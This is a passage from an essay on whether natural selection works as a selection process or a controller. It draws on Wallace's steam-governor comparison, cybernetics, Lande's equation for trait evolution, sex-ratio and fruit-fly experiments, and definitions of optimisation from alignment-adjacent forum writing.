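Breeding also provides outputs, but it sometimes changes the mechanism of selection too. If a farmer leaves a flock to fend for itself on an island for fifty years and then collects the survivors, natural selection has worked as usual and the farmer has only taken the result. This case shows that an output can be added without changing the mechanism. A farmer who chooses the parents in every generation also changes the test that the sheep must pass, as do laboratories that evolve microbes for human purposes. Lalejini et al., in *Artificial selection methods from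 evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution of microbes*, compared ways of choosing which microbes continue, and two methods from computing looked promising.

The multiplicative weights rule is a clearer example of the same point, because the same update serves two purposes. The investor uses it online because she wants each day's gains. Chastain also describes using it to solve a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The program plays the game against itself for many rounds, then returns a nearly optimal strategy for each player. For ten possible moves and an error of at most 0.1, his formula requires 922 rounds, and it doesn't matter who wins them.

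Demski notices something similar about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Researchers developed it with online problems in mind but often use it offline, to produce a capable system before putting it to work. Even his missile could become part of an offline process if an engineer test-fired twenty different designs and kept only the best, using each flight as a trial.

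Whether natural selection has a final output therefore depends largely on what someone does with the results. In the wild nobody uses them, so natural selection fails Demski's fourth mark of a selection process. That tells us little about how it works, because a farmer who arrived on the island with plans for the results could make it meet the mark without changing the process itself.

Failed trials matter in a different way, because they can affect whether the process continues. In De Jong's genetic algorithm, scores matter only in relation to one another, so if every string in a population of 100 scores badly, the next generation still contains 100 strings. But if every wolf in a population does badly, the population shrinks and may eventually die out. A gambler with a limited supply of coins has the same problem, since she can go broke before she finds the better machine. In this respect,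 natural selection in wild populations is online whether or not anyone is waiting for a result, and it is more thoroughly online than the programs that imitate it.

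## Does natural selection work like a governor or a thermostat?

People have compared natural selection to a controller since the theory was first published. In *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, the essay he sent to Darwin in 1858, Wallace wrote that selection works exactly like the centrifugal governor of a steam engine, which "checks and corrects any irregularities almost before they become evident".

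A governor of this kind has two heavy balls on hinged arms that spin with the engine. If the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. This is control in Demski's sense, because the governor corrects the engine's speed during a single run.

Wallace wanted to explain why a weakness in one part of an animal so often comes with a strength in another. Birds with weak feet tend to have powerful wings, and animals without weapons tend to run fast. He argued that a variety with both weak feet and weak wings would struggle from the start, so a defect without a compensating strength could never grow large.

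The comparison is loose in one respect, because a governor slows the engine that is running too fast, while a bird with weak feet and weak wings dies. Only a group of birds can return to normal, and it does so because the badly built ones leave fewer descendants. The historian Peter Bowler argues that the competing "varieties" in Wallace's essay are local populations, not individuals. If he is right, a correction may require a whole population to disappear.

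### An essay with two theses

The governor comparison also seems to contradict the essay's title, since an engine with a governor doesn't depart indefinitely from its original speed. Naturalists at the time argued that species are fixed, because domestic varieties left to themselves return to the ancestral form. Wallace replied that wild varieties behave differently. Suppose a species has produced one inferior variety and one superior one, and a long drought comes. The inferior variety dies out first, then the parent species. When the rains return, the superior variety fills the whole area, and it can't go back to the old form because that form would lose the competition. The new population then varies too, and Wallace saw no definite limit to how far this could go.

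He thought one principle produced both results. If racehorses and quickly fattening pigs were turned loose on the pampas, they would either die out or lose their extreme qualities, because a wild animal needs all its powers in proportion. On this reading, selection keeps the fit between an animal and its way of life steady, and the animal's form may have to change to preserve it. A thermostat similarly runs the heater longer in January than in May to keep the room at the same temperature.

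Wallace said this more plainly in later life. *Wallace on the Balance of Nature* (Smith 2021) collects fifty years of Wallace's remarks on the subject. In 1889 he wrote that selection preserves the existing balance among species as long as conditions stay the same. In 1908 he added that the causes that keep a species adjusted to its environment will also readjust it when the environment changes.

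That deals with changing environments, but the superior variety in Wallace's 1858 essay is better than its parent species even under the old conditions. The drought only makes it replace the parent species sooner. Improvement in a constant environment looks more like climbing a hill than correcting an error. Lenski's bacteria are a clear example, since they were still becoming fitter after 60,000 generations in the same liquid. In 1877, Wallace answered that a species in constant conditions eventually uses up the useful variations and then stops changing.

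### From the governor to cybernetics

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who was interested in cybernetics, the study of self-regulation in machines, organisms and societies, rediscovered the passage in the twentieth century. Smith (2004) quotes his interpretation in *Wallace's Unfinished Business*. Bateson described a governor as a closed chain of causes with at least one link where more of one thing produces less of the next. In a steam engine, for example, running faster reduces the supply of steam. Such a chain corrects itself if it has a supply of energy. Bateson concluded in 1972 that Wallace had proposed the first cybernetic model, and that natural selection acts mainly to keep species unvarying.

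In 1979 Bateson suggested that cybernetics might have begun a hundred years earlier if biologists had followed Wallace instead of Darwin. This is hard to believe, because engineers were already using governors, and James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical analysis of them in 1868 without starting such a movement.

A more serious difficulty, according to Smith, is that negative feedback returns a system to where it was, so on its own it can't explain how anything new evolves. He says Bateson could have drawn on a 1963 paper by Magoroh Maruyama, which described both processes that counter deviations and processes that amplify them.

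The Soviet biologist Ivan Schmalhausen developed the cybernetic view in more detail. Levit, Hossfeld and Olsson (2006), in *From the "Modern Synthesis" to cybernetics*, describe his research programme, which also aimed to join the study of evolution with that of embryonic development. In his article *Evolution and Cybernetics* (1960), Schmalhausen treats the population as what is regulated and the ecological community around it as the regulator. Hereditary information passes from one generation to the next through the reproductive cells. Information travels back through living organisms, whose success or failure in the community determines which hereditary information continues.

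This version is clearer than Wallace's because it specifies what is being controlled. The regulator is strange, though. A wolf population's prey, rivals and parasites affect which wolves breed, but none of them acts to restore the wolves to a particular state, and they are evolving too.

### Looking for the parts

Engineers usually divide a controller into a sensor that measures something, a set point that the measurement should match, a comparison between the two, and an actuator that changes the thing measured. The table shows what, if anything, corresponds to each part in a wolf population whose leg length is evolving.

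| Part | Thermostat | Steam governor | Wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A thermometer | The spinning balls | Wolves with legs of different lengths hunt and raise different numbers of cubs |
| Set point | The temperature on the dial | The speed at which the balls hold the valve still | The leg length that would leave the most cubs in present conditions |
| Comparison | A switch that responds to the gap between thermometer and dial | No separate part | Some wolves out-reproduce others |
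| Actuator | The heater | The steam valve | Cubs inherit the leg length of the wolves that bred most |

Like wolves, a governor has no dial for setting a target. Its target speed follows from the weight of its balls and the shape of its linkage, and engineers still count it as a controller. So the lack of an explicit target is a poor reason to deny that natural selection is a controller.

A bigger problem is that a thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set temperature, whereas nothing compares the average wolf with an ideal wolf. Wolves only do better or worse than other wolves. Without heritable differences in leg length, selection couldn't correct the average even if it were far from the best length. A thermostat, by contrast, can detect that a room is too cold without comparing it with other rooms. Any control over a population's average leg length therefore depends on side-by-side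 trials, which are the mark of selection in Demski's sense.

### An equation for correction

The geneticist Russell Lande put the correction into mathematical form in 1976. Let z be the population's mean for some trait and θ (theta) the optimum, the value that gives the highest fitness. Individual values, x, follow a bell curve around z with variance P. Fitness falls away on both sides of the optimum:

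w(x) = exp[−(x − θ)²/(2ω²)].

The larger ω² is, the weaker the selection. When ω² is large, an individual far from the optimum still does nearly as well as one at the optimum.

If each individual counts in proportion to its fitness, the mean of those that breed is

(ω²z + Pθ)/(ω² + P),

which lies between the old mean and the optimum. Selection has therefore moved the mean by −P(z − θ)/(ω² + P). The offspring keep only the fraction G/P of this shift, where G is the additive genetic variance of the trait, the part of P that parents reliably pass on. Multiplying the two gives the change per generation:

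Δz = −k(z − θ), with k = G/(ω² + P).

Suppose G is 0.5, P is 1 and ω² is 24, so that k is 0.02. A population whose mean is 2 units above the optimum moves down by 0.04 in the first generation and slightly less in each later generation. The deviation halves about every 34 generations. Engineers call this proportional control because the correction is proportional to the error.

If the optimum instead rises by 0.01 per generation, the population falls behind until the gap is large enough for each generation's correction to match that rise. This happens when 0.02 times the gap equals 0.01, so the mean stays 0.5 units behind for as long as the optimum keeps moving. Engineers remove this kind of lag by adding a term that grows as errors accumulate. Lande's equation has no such term, so the correction depends on the current gap and not on how long the population has lagged.

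In this example, a lag of 0.5 units lowers mean fitness by only about half a per cent. If the optimum moved ten times as fast, the lag would be 5 units and mean fitness would be 39 per cent below its maximum. A population that produces few surplus offspring might die out before its lag grew that large.

Drift adds noise by changing the mean at random each generation. If N individuals breed, the change has variance G/N. In the example, the mean would typically wander about 0.1 units from the optimum with 1,000 breeders and about 0.5 units with 50.

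Traits can also interfere with one another. Nourmohammad and Eksin (2021), in *Optimal evolutionary control for artificial selection on molecular phenotypes*, use a version of the equation for several traits, in which variation in one trait can be correlated with variation in another. If long-legged wolves also tend to have large heads, selection for longer legs will enlarge heads that were already the right size, until selection on heads shrinks them again. A house would behave similarly if the heater for one room also warmed the next.

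### The same equation as a hill climb

Lande's equation has a second reading. Averaging w(x) over the bell curve gives the mean fitness W, whose logarithm is

ln W = constant − (z − θ)²/[2(ω² + P)].

The slope of this curve at z is −(z − θ)/(ω² + P). Multiplying by G gives Lande's equation again, so

Δz = G × (slope of ln W).

The population therefore climbs log mean fitness by gradient ascent, as in the asexual model, but the average of a trait changes instead of the frequencies of types. This assumes that fitness does not depend on which other individuals are present, and that G and P stay roughly constant.

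We can therefore describe the same movement as correcting an error or as climbing a hill, and describing it as error correction doesn't by itself show that there is a controller. A cup of coffee has no thermostat, but it also cools according to Lande's equation, with z as its temperature and θ as the room's.

Bateson's remark about energy suggests one way a controller differs from cooling coffee. Coffee cools because heat leaks out, whereas a controller uses a weak signal to direct a more powerful process, as a governor's small balls direct the steam. Robertson (1991), in *Feedback Theory and Darwinian Evolution*, identifies growth as the biological counterpart of an amplifier's gain. Reproduction lets a slight advantage in a few wolves change a whole population. In this respect a population is more like a governor than the coffee is, but so is a genetic algorithm, which copies its better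 strings.

### Sex ratios that return to equality

The best evidence of correction would come from pushing a population away from its supposed set point and watching it return. Biologists have done this with the ratio of males to females.

Basolo (2001), in *The effect of intrasexual fitness differences on genotype frequency stability*, notes that Darwin found the sex ratio so intricate that he left the problem for the future. Fisher explained it in 1930. If 100 females and 25 males produce 400 young, the average female has 4 offspring and the average male has 16, because each offspring has one mother and one father. Parents who produce mainly sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and genes for producing sons will spread. This advantage shrinks as males become more common, disappears when the sexes are equally common, and reverses if males become the majority.

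This is negative feedback in Bateson's sense, since more males mean less advantage in producing males. The equal ratio also doesn't maximise mean fitness. In a species whose males contribute only sperm, a population with extra females could usually produce more young. It is therefore more natural to describe this case as feedback than as a population moving towards whatever is best for it.

Conover and Van Voorhees (1990), in *Evolution of a balanced sex ratio by frequency-dependent selection in a fish*, tested the prediction in silversides, small fish whose sex depends on genes and water temperature. They kept five populations at artificial constant temperatures, which at first made one sex much more common. Over five to six years, the rarer sex became more common in later generations until the ratio was balanced.

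Basolo points out that neither this experiment nor a similar one on fruit flies checked whether sons and daughters require equal investment from their parents. Fisher's theory predicts that parents will invest equally in the two sexes, which gives equal numbers only if a son requires as much investment as a daughter. If a son requires twice as much, the ratio should settle at one son for every two daughters. In southern platyfish, Basolo found no difference in the investment required. In her earlier study of the same species, populations that she started with unequal sex ratios moved towards equality along the paths that computer simulations had predicted.

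Basolo's 2001 experiment showed that the feedback can preserve the sex ratio while selection changes the genotypes behind it. Platyfish have three sex chromosomes, W, X and Y. Fish with XX, WX or WY are female, and those with XY or YY are male, so many different mixtures of genotypes produce equal numbers of the sexes. Basolo set up two populations of 104 fish with equal numbers of males and females and a mixture of genotypes that should have been stable. After 28 weeks the proportion of males was still close to half, at 0.47 and 0.49, but XX females had risen from 4 to 14 per cent of the fish, apparently because the X chromosome carried a gene for early maturity.

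Correction also needs suitable variants. *Stochastic Epigenetic Modification and Evolution of Sex Determination in Vertebrates* models a population with too many males, in which a mutation arises that makes animals with two copies female. Once the mutation is established, the sex ratio moves to equality from any starting point. In a finite population, chance may eliminate the mutation before it is established.

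Some genes work against the correction. A driving X chromosome gets into more than its share of a male's sperm, so males that carry one father mostly daughters. *X chromosome drive is constrained by sexual selection and influences ornament evolution* followed such a chromosome in flies for 11 generations, starting at a frequency of about one third. Where the experimenters removed sexual selection by keeping the flies in pairs, the chromosome spread and the young became increasingly female. It declined in the lines where sexual selection continued. Selection can therefore drive a population away from the state it would otherwise return to. This doesn't refute Fisher, whose argument assumes that parents pass on their chromosomes fairly.

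### Following the seasons

A thermostat must also respond when the weather changes or somebody turns the dial. In "adaptive tracking", a population's gene frequencies follow a changing environment because the population already contains variants that suit different conditions. Biologists often study this in fruit flies from temperate regions, which take only 10 to 15 days per generation and go through about 15 generations a year, according to *A cosmopolitan inversion facilitates seasonal adaptation in overwintering Drosophila*.

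Rudman and colleagues (2022), in *Direct observation of adaptive tracking on ecological time scales in Drosophila*, followed ten outdoor populations for about ten generations, from summer to late autumn. Traits and gene frequencies evolved in parallel across the populations, and the direction of change shifted repeatedly. Drift would not have produced this parallel change. Bitter and colleagues (2024) sampled outdoor populations more often, every one or two generations, and found that selection reversed direction even within a single phase of population growth or decline.

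More recent experiments of the same kind have looked at particular traits and causes. *Drosophila melanogaster pigmentation demonstrates adaptive phenotypic parallelism over multiple spatiotemporal scales* reports that late-season flies were paler than early-season ones, as in the wild, across nine outdoor populations. Beltz, Bitter and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in the resource environment affects patterns of seasonal adaptation*, found that changing the flies' diet altered how the populations evolved but had no significant effect on the number of adults.

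However, seasonal change isn't always evolution. Flies survive freezing better if they have already spent time in the cold, and this ability varies over the year. Stone, Erickson and Bergland (2019), in *Phenotypic plasticity, but not adaptive tracking, underlies seasonal variation*, found that individual flies were adjusting their bodies to the temperature, without any change in the population's genes. This physiological control is much faster than natural selection because the same fly can sense the cold and respond to it.

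Lande's equation shows how hard it is for a population to keep up with the seasons. Suppose the optimum rises and falls smoothly once a year, or every 15 generations. If k is 0.02, the population's mean will swing only about 5 per cent as far as the optimum and peak about three months late. The population would match its surroundings no better than one that stayed at the yearly average. To follow three quarters of the swing, it would need a k of nearly 0.4. Experiments with many flies can detect small shifts, so the seasonal results don't prove that real populations follow the optimum this closely. If they do, selection must be far stronger than in the example, or the flies must have much more heritable variation.

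The fly experiments show that populations respond quickly, but they don't measure where the optimum was from month to month. An optimiser that kept running while somebody changed its scoring rule would also follow the changes. The fly experiments are weaker evidence for a controller than the silversides, for which Fisher's theory predicts the end state.

### Do proteins show optimal control?

Wallace's governor also inspired Chakrabarti, Rabitz and McLendon (2008), who claim in *Optimal control of evolutionary dynamics* to have found the first direct, quantitative evidence that evolution regulates itself at the molecular level.

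Their evidence concerns the electron transport chain, a series of proteins that pass electrons along and use the energy released to pump protons across a membrane. The cell uses the build-up of protons to make ATP. Each electron-carrying protein has a redox potential, a measure in millivolts of how strongly it attracts electrons.

In earlier work, members of the team had altered amino acids near the active site of one such protein, cytochrome b562. The natural protein has a potential of 167 millivolts, and almost all the altered versions had lower potentials, by 60 millivolts on average. The natural value is thus at the upper end of the range that mutations can reach. In published data, other electron-transport proteins also had natural potentials at one end of their range, some at the upper end and others at the lower end.

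The bias is much stronger in some proteins than in others. Chakrabarti and colleagues fitted bell curves to the data to estimate how often a mutation should shift the potential in the rarer direction. If neither direction were favoured, the figure would be 50 per cent. They got about 5 per cent for cytochrome b562, but 28 per cent for a ferredoxin and 34 per cent for both cytochrome b5 and rubredoxin, so "extreme" overstates the bias in those last three.

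To explain the pattern, Chakrabarti and colleagues turned to optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing the best sequence of actions. They treated the redox potentials as the controls and the proton pumps as the thing under control, and assumed that evolution maximises a benefit such as the amount of ATP. In their model, the pumps evolve according to

dx/dt = f + gε,

where x describes the state of a pump, ε is the redox potential, and f and g depend on the state of the whole chain. The potential can only vary between two limits.

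Because this equation is linear in ε, a larger change in a helpful direction always helps more. The best value of ε is therefore always its upper or lower limit, and it switches suddenly from one to the other when the benefit changes sign. Engineers call this "bang-bang" control, and the hot-tub heater in the comments on Demski's post works this way. If evolution works the same way, redox potentials should now be at their limits and mutations should move them in only one direction.

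The data are consistent with this explanation, but also with simpler ones. Ordinary selection for a high potential would also push it as high as it could go, after which most mutations would lower it. Chakrabarti and colleagues reject this partly because they see no obvious benefit in an extreme potential, and partly because of four related proteins, the cytochromes c′. Two have potentials of −5 and −8 millivolts, and the other two are at about +100 and +130. They treat the four as points on one evolutionary path and argue that direct selection would have had to reverse repeatedly for no known reason. But the four come from different bacteria, and each may have evolved to suit its own species.

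The prediction also assumes that an extreme potential carries no penalty. If it does carry a penalty, the same theory allows intermediate values, and Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that optimal control could then operate without bang-bang behaviour. This makes the general claim very difficult to refute. Nourmohammad and Eksin, who cite the result with approval, add that the pattern might reflect only biochemical constraints.

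The study also has little to do with Wallace's governor. A governor measures a deviation and corrects it, and Chakrabarti and colleagues observed neither step. One can calculate an optimal sequence of actions in advance and follow it without feedback. They also state that their finding implies nothing about the mechanism by which evolution reaches the optimum, which was the subject of Wallace's comparison. The redox data are a reason to study these proteins further, but they don't strengthen the case that natural selection is a controller.

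### A breeder with a target

People can control evolution from outside. Nourmohammad and Eksin work out how a breeder should do this, using the example of a breeder who wants pink cows although natural selection doesn't favour them. All four parts of a controller are easy to find here. The breeder measures the cows' colour, has a target colour in mind, compares the two and decides which cows will breed.

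In this model, natural selection pulls a trait towards its own optimum while the breeder pulls it towards a target. The breeder tries to limit both the trait's distance from the target and the amount of intervention. Under one convenient assumption about how intervention is penalised, the best policy is simply to remove individuals at a rate that rises with their distance from the target.

A breeder can also plan. Nourmohammad and Eksin stress that an action that looks poor now may be the best in the long run, because it makes better actions possible later. A breeder who knows that large heads come with long legs can select on both traits at once to avoid the side effect. Natural selection can't favour a change that is harmful now but would lead to a gain later, because only the present generation's survival and reproduction affect which genes spread.

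Some laboratories have automated the breeder's job. A device called a morbidostat measures how fast a population of microbes is growing and adjusts the dose of antibiotic to keep suppressing its growth. The dose rises as the microbes evolve resistance. The device is a feedback controller, and the evolving population is what it acts on.

Natural selection continues to act while a breeder selects. Suppose it pulls a trait towards 0 with a k of 0.02, and a breeder pulls the same trait towards 10 with a k of 0.18. The mean will settle at 9, where the two pulls cancel. If the breeder then releases the population, natural selection will halve the mean to 4.5 in about 34 generations, provided the population survives and still has enough heritable variation. Wallace described this return to the wild type, although he expected it within a few generations.

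### When selection amplifies a change

In all these examples, the optimum stays fixed or moves independently of the population. Robertson considers whether the population itself can move it. Polar bears that grow thicker fur don't change the climate, so he says there is no feedback. Sex ratios and the numbers of predators and prey involve negative feedback. Body size can involve positive feedback, because an animal has an advantage in a fight or a contest for mates if it is slightly larger than its rivals, whatever their size.

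Lande's equation would still apply to Robertson's polar bears, and the gap between their fur and the best fur for the climate would shrink. Robertson finds no feedback because he looks for a loop that runs through the environment. In Lande's equation, the loop runs from the population's mean trait to the differences in fitness and back to the mean. A population can therefore correct itself without any feedback through the environment.

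The correction would fail for body size, for example, if the optimum were always 1 unit above the population's mean. The error z − θ would then always be −1, so with a k of 0.02 the mean would rise by 0.02 every generation, or 2 units in a hundred generations, but never get closer to the optimum. A thermostat would behave the same way if warming the room also raised its setting.

Physical limits eventually oppose the trend, since very large animals need more food and stronger bones. According to Robertson, the trend may stop when the advantage of being larger than one's neighbours no longer outweighs the disadvantages, or the population may keep following its local optimum to sizes at which extinction becomes likely, much as in evolutionary suicide.

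Robertson suggests that loops of this kind explain why so many lineages have evolved towards larger size. His evidence is mostly fossil patterns that would fit his model, and he admits that they don't prove it. As a test, he predicts that animals that rarely compete directly, such as filter feeders buried in mud, should not show the trend. The shellfish *Lingula* has changed very little in over 400 million years. But a strong pull towards a fixed optimum would also keep it the same, so we can't use *Lingula* to determine whether positive feedback enlarged other animals.

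He also thinks that negative loops are probably more common than positive ones, because positive loops soon destroy themselves. If so, biologists will mostly see stabilising feedback in living species, and may wrongly conclude that natural selection has a general tendency to stabilise. In fact, the same differences in reproduction drive both the return of the sex ratio and the growth in size.

### Finding the set point

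An engineer can calculate a governor's target speed from the weights and the linkage before starting the engine, even if no dial sets that speed. Similarly, a biologist would need to work out θ for a population without waiting to see where the population settles. Otherwise, any stable trait would by definition be at its set point, and any changing trait would be moving to a new one.

Wallace had already noticed this problem. In a notebook of about 1855, which Smith quotes, he attacked the geologist Charles Lyell's talk of a balance among species. Wallace pointed out that some species are rare and others common, and that locusts devastate whole regions, and he asked where the balance was. He would admit a balance if somebody could describe a condition that would prove it was missing, but he asked, "what state is that?"

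The theory can be tested for the sex ratio, because it would be contradicted by a population that stayed at four females to every male even though sons and daughters required equal parental investment and each gene copy had an equal chance of being passed on. To test it for leg length or body size, a biologist would have to measure how reproduction varies with the trait, use that to estimate the optimum, and check that the population moves towards it at about the rate its heritable variation allows.

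## Are selection and control two kinds of process or two kinds of analysis?

Even after measuring a population's optimum, a biologist can use Lande's equation to describe the population's approach to it as either correcting an error or climbing a hill. Demski suspected that something similar was true more generally, and suggested at the end of *Selection vs Control* that "selection" and "control" might be names for two ways of analysing a process.

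His reason was that calling something a selection process requires knowing what happens inside it, namely that it tries out options and evaluates them, while calling something a control process requires knowing only how well it does its job. Either kind of process can be studied by its inner workings or by its performance. An engineer can treat a search program as a sealed box and ask how its one answer performs in use, or open up a controller and look for parts that correspond to goals or plans.

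The two analyses of natural selection can describe the same population very differently and both be correct. From the inside, the population of cooperators and defectors is a fully working selection process, because the two types compete and the fitter one spreads in every generation. From the outside, the population's mean fitness keeps falling.

A co-author of the paper that prompted Demski's post agreed in the comments that selection and control are better treated as two kinds of analysis. But not every process contains a search. Simulated annealing tries thousands of candidates, whereas a thermostat consists of a thermometer and a switch. An analyst can describe the thermostat *as if* it compared "on" with "off" and picked the better one, but it never tries both. Demski accepted that for controllers like this the analyst has to postulate the missing parts. Whether a process contains a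 search therefore doesn't depend on how someone chooses to analyse it.

### Stances

Other commenters on Demski's post called the choice between selection and control a matter of "stance", and one pointed to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. One can calculate the behaviour of its circuits from physics, assume that it will work as its designers intended, or assume that it wants to win and will play accordingly. Someone playing against the computer has little choice but to use the third way, called the intentional stance, because calculating from physics would take far too long.

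Similarly, one could treat a guided missile as a selector whose options are its possible flight paths. One commenter thought that even "natural selection" was only a convenient name for a pattern, and that it is only approximately an optimiser. Making this description exact would mean adding corrections until it was as complicated as the world itself. The sickle-cell and rock-paper-scissors cases are such corrections. But every simplified description needs corrections, so this doesn't show that selection and control describe natural selection equally well. Unlike the short-legged wolves, which really existed, the missile's other flight paths are still only imaginary.

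### Weighing rocks

John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, tried to give the distinction a more factual basis in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. With a balance scale, she can take the rocks one at a time, discard any that are heavier than the reference weight, and compare each of the others with the best so far. Or she can weigh every rock first, enter the results in a spreadsheet, go through the same steps with the numbers, and fetch the winning rock. The algorithm is the same, but the first search takes place in the world (the territory) and the second in a model (the map).

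Making a map takes effort and introduces new errors, such as a badly calibrated scale or a mislabelled rock, but the map can be reused. If the reference weight changes, someone with the spreadsheet can still find the answer in it, whereas the person with the balance has to start again.

By this distinction, natural selection searches in the world. A winter affects how many long-legged and short-legged wolves survive, without anybody measuring their legs. The population has no model for calculating how its variants would do in a different climate, so when the climate changes, selection among them depends on how they do under the new conditions.

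Wentworth thought that map and territory were usually the right way to understand Demski's two clusters, with selectors searching a map and controllers acting on the world. Evolution doesn't fit this scheme, because he lists it among Demski's selectors although it has no map. He also counts it as search in the world, along with thermostats and water flowing downhill. He argues that an objectively defined search space exists only in a model, and that evolution samples only a small part of the space of DNA sequences. This is fair for sequences no organism has ever carried, but variants already in a population can compete without anyone listing the possible ones.

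The rocks also show that whether a process compares options is a separate matter from whether it uses a model. Demski himself noted that a missile might track its target with a simple model and still do no searching. All four combinations are possible:

| | Compares many options | Steers along one path |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a model | A chess program examining moves | A missile that models its target's position |
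| Uses no model | A person comparing rocks on a balance; natural selection in a population | A thermostat |

Commenter A listed the lack of a map among the features that make evolution look like a controller, but the person with the balance also has no map, and she is plainly selecting.

The 2026 forum post *Optimisation* distinguishes "selective" processes, which keep what has worked, from "predictive" ones, which act on predictions about what will work. Bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic are an example of the first, and a hacker looking for a way into a secure system is an example of the second. This distinction differs slightly from Demski's, since the post counts a program that searches ahead in Connect Four as predictive, whereas Demski counts such a search as selection. When a commenter asked whether prediction is just selection among hypotheses, another replied that a predictive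 optimiser must include beliefs about the outside world, but that its other parts can be selective.

Natural selection counts as selection under both schemes, but gradient descent is harder to classify. The post calls it selection, but one reader objected that it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that each step could be seen as the winner among all the small steps the program might have taken. This reply counts imaginary alternatives as competitors. The same reasoning would make a missile a selector, and natural selection qualifies without it.

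### Returning after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines optimisation without mentioning options or models. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting states, called its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it will roll to the bottom even after a push. Billiard balls don't, because moving one changes where they all come to rest, and neither does a satellite, because a push leaves it in a new orbit.

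The silversides meet this definition well, because their sex ratio returned to balance after the experimenters disturbed it. Lenski's bacteria meet it less well, because their fitness keeps rising without reaching an end state. Flint allows for such cases, using the example of a person whose bank balance can always go higher.

His definition can also include populations that Yudkowsky's and Demski's would exclude. When three types replace one another in a circle, the population has no fixed ranking to climb. But if the population always returned to the same cycle after a disturbance, the states in that cycle could be its target set. If each disturbance moved it to a different cycle, it would be like the satellite.

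Evolutionary suicide is a more awkward case. If we describe the group-hunting species only by its numbers, the population moves from a wide range of sizes to a single size, zero, so it seems to be optimising for extinction. If we describe it by the arrangement of its atoms, as Flint recommends, a great many arrangements count as extinction, so the target may no longer be small. Adam Shimi, who otherwise favours the definition, raised this problem of size in a comment on *Selection vs Control*, asking whether a system would still count if its target set left out only one of its possible states.

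Some evolving populations therefore meet Flint's definition of an optimising system under some conditions, which is roughly the conclusion of the argument about maximising fitness. We can't use the definition to decide whether they are selectors or controllers, because a thermostat in a cold room and a computer running simulated annealing may both meet it.

Shimi tried to fill this gap by distinguishing internal optimisation (search inside a system) from external optimisation (Flint's kind). He regarded internal optimisation as a special case of external optimisation. Wentworth objected that a search normally takes place within a model, and if the model is wrong, the system may find excellent plans and still achieve nothing in the world. Shimi replied that the program's own memory would at least be moving reliably towards a solution. Wentworth answered that this redraws the boundary of the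 system to include only the program.

The objection matters less for natural selection. The wolves being tested are also the population that changes, so no separate plan could succeed on paper and fail in practice. If we take the population and its surroundings as the system, natural selection is an internal search. Whether it is also external optimisation depends on whether the population tends towards a target set, as the silversides do.

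### Is there really no map?

A chess program rates a move before playing it, but natural selection has no separate evaluation stage. When a long-legged wolf raises six cubs and a short-legged one raises three, those births are both the test result and the change in the population. One could therefore defend A's remark that evolution has no map by arguing that, without a separate evaluation stage, it has nowhere to keep one.

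The frequencies of the variants are a sort of record. If 60 per cent of a population has long legs, that figure partly reflects how well long-legged wolves did in earlier winters, much as the investor's probabilities reflected her advisers' past tips. But the record consists of the wolves themselves. Some bacteria come closer to having a separate map, because chemicals inside the cell register how much sugar is around it and affect which way it swims. This is a very simple model inside a single organism, and the population as a whole has nothing equivalent.

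Learning theory explains how a system that improves by small steps can store knowledge of past experience and use it to direct later behaviour. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that recent formal results connect evolution to the same principles, and that these might explain several puzzles, including how populations evolve the ability to evolve.

The proposed memory lies in how organisms develop. Suppose a species lives through alternating cold and warm periods. Thick fur and short ears are best in the cold, and thin fur and long ears are best in the warmth. A mutation appears that makes the gene for thick fur also switch on the gene for short ears. This helps immediately in the cold, because animals with thick fur more reliably have short ears too. It does no harm in the warmth, when both genes are off. Selection can therefore spread the link without foresight.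 If ten traits become linked in this way, a single mutation can later change all of them, which would have taken ten mutations before.

The links between genes contain information about which traits used to be useful together. Neural networks store patterns similarly, in the strengths of the connections between their units. In models of gene networks, researchers have found what they call developmental memory, in which a population adapts quickly to an environment its ancestors had already met.

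In a University of Southampton press release, Watson said that learning theory "is not just a different way of describing" Darwin's idea, because it implies that evolution could anticipate what future environments will require. The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* makes the related claim that noisy selection on the structure of genomes can make evolution "effectively non-myopic". Both claims hold only so far as the future resembles the past. If the next cold period favoured thick fur and *long* ears, the old link between thick fur and short ears would slow adaptation.

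Even where the memory helps, it affects which variants are likely to appear, and they still have to compete in the world, so it isn't a map in the sense of Wentworth's spreadsheet. Demski mentions a similar kind of program, called an estimation-of-distribution algorithm. It builds a statistical model of the candidates that have scored well, uses the model to generate the next batch, and tests each of them as before. A was therefore right that a population has no map for comparing variants, but evolved development can roughly guide which variants arise.

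### Which system?

Flint considers a tree that grows back after someone cuts it down at the base. He argues that natural selection may have produced the seed, but it isn't what makes this particular tree grow. Similarly, we have to specify which system we mean before we can decide whether an evolving system selects or steers.

The system could be a single line of descent, traced from a living wolf back through her mother and her mother's mother. This line has followed one path, and every ancestor in it lived long enough to breed, so it resembles a missile that has never made a fatal turn. It looks guided only because tracing back from a survivor leaves out the many other lines that died out. Those failed trials are included if the system is the whole population.

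Life on Earth as a whole is also a single case, like a population of one. A great deal of selection goes on inside the biosphere, but the biosphere doesn't compete with another one. Flint calls life on Earth an optimising system, and he defines an existential catastrophe as a disturbance that pushes it out of its basin of attraction. But he doesn't specify the small set of states towards which life as a whole is supposed to tend, which makes the claim hard to test.

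At a lower level, *Fruit of Preterition* describes individual organisms as coalitions of smaller replicators. A gene can then outcompete others inside the body while harming the population, as a driving X chromosome does.

The answer therefore changes from one level to another, but it isn't a matter of taste. Flint warns that "is X an optimizer?" won't always have an answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. The question of whether the wolves, their genes or the winter does the optimising probably has no answer either, but whether a given population contains heritable variants that leave different numbers of young is a question of fact.

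### If it depends on the observer, does it explain anything?

One could object that if selection and control are only ways of analysing a process, calling natural selection one or the other explains nothing about evolution.

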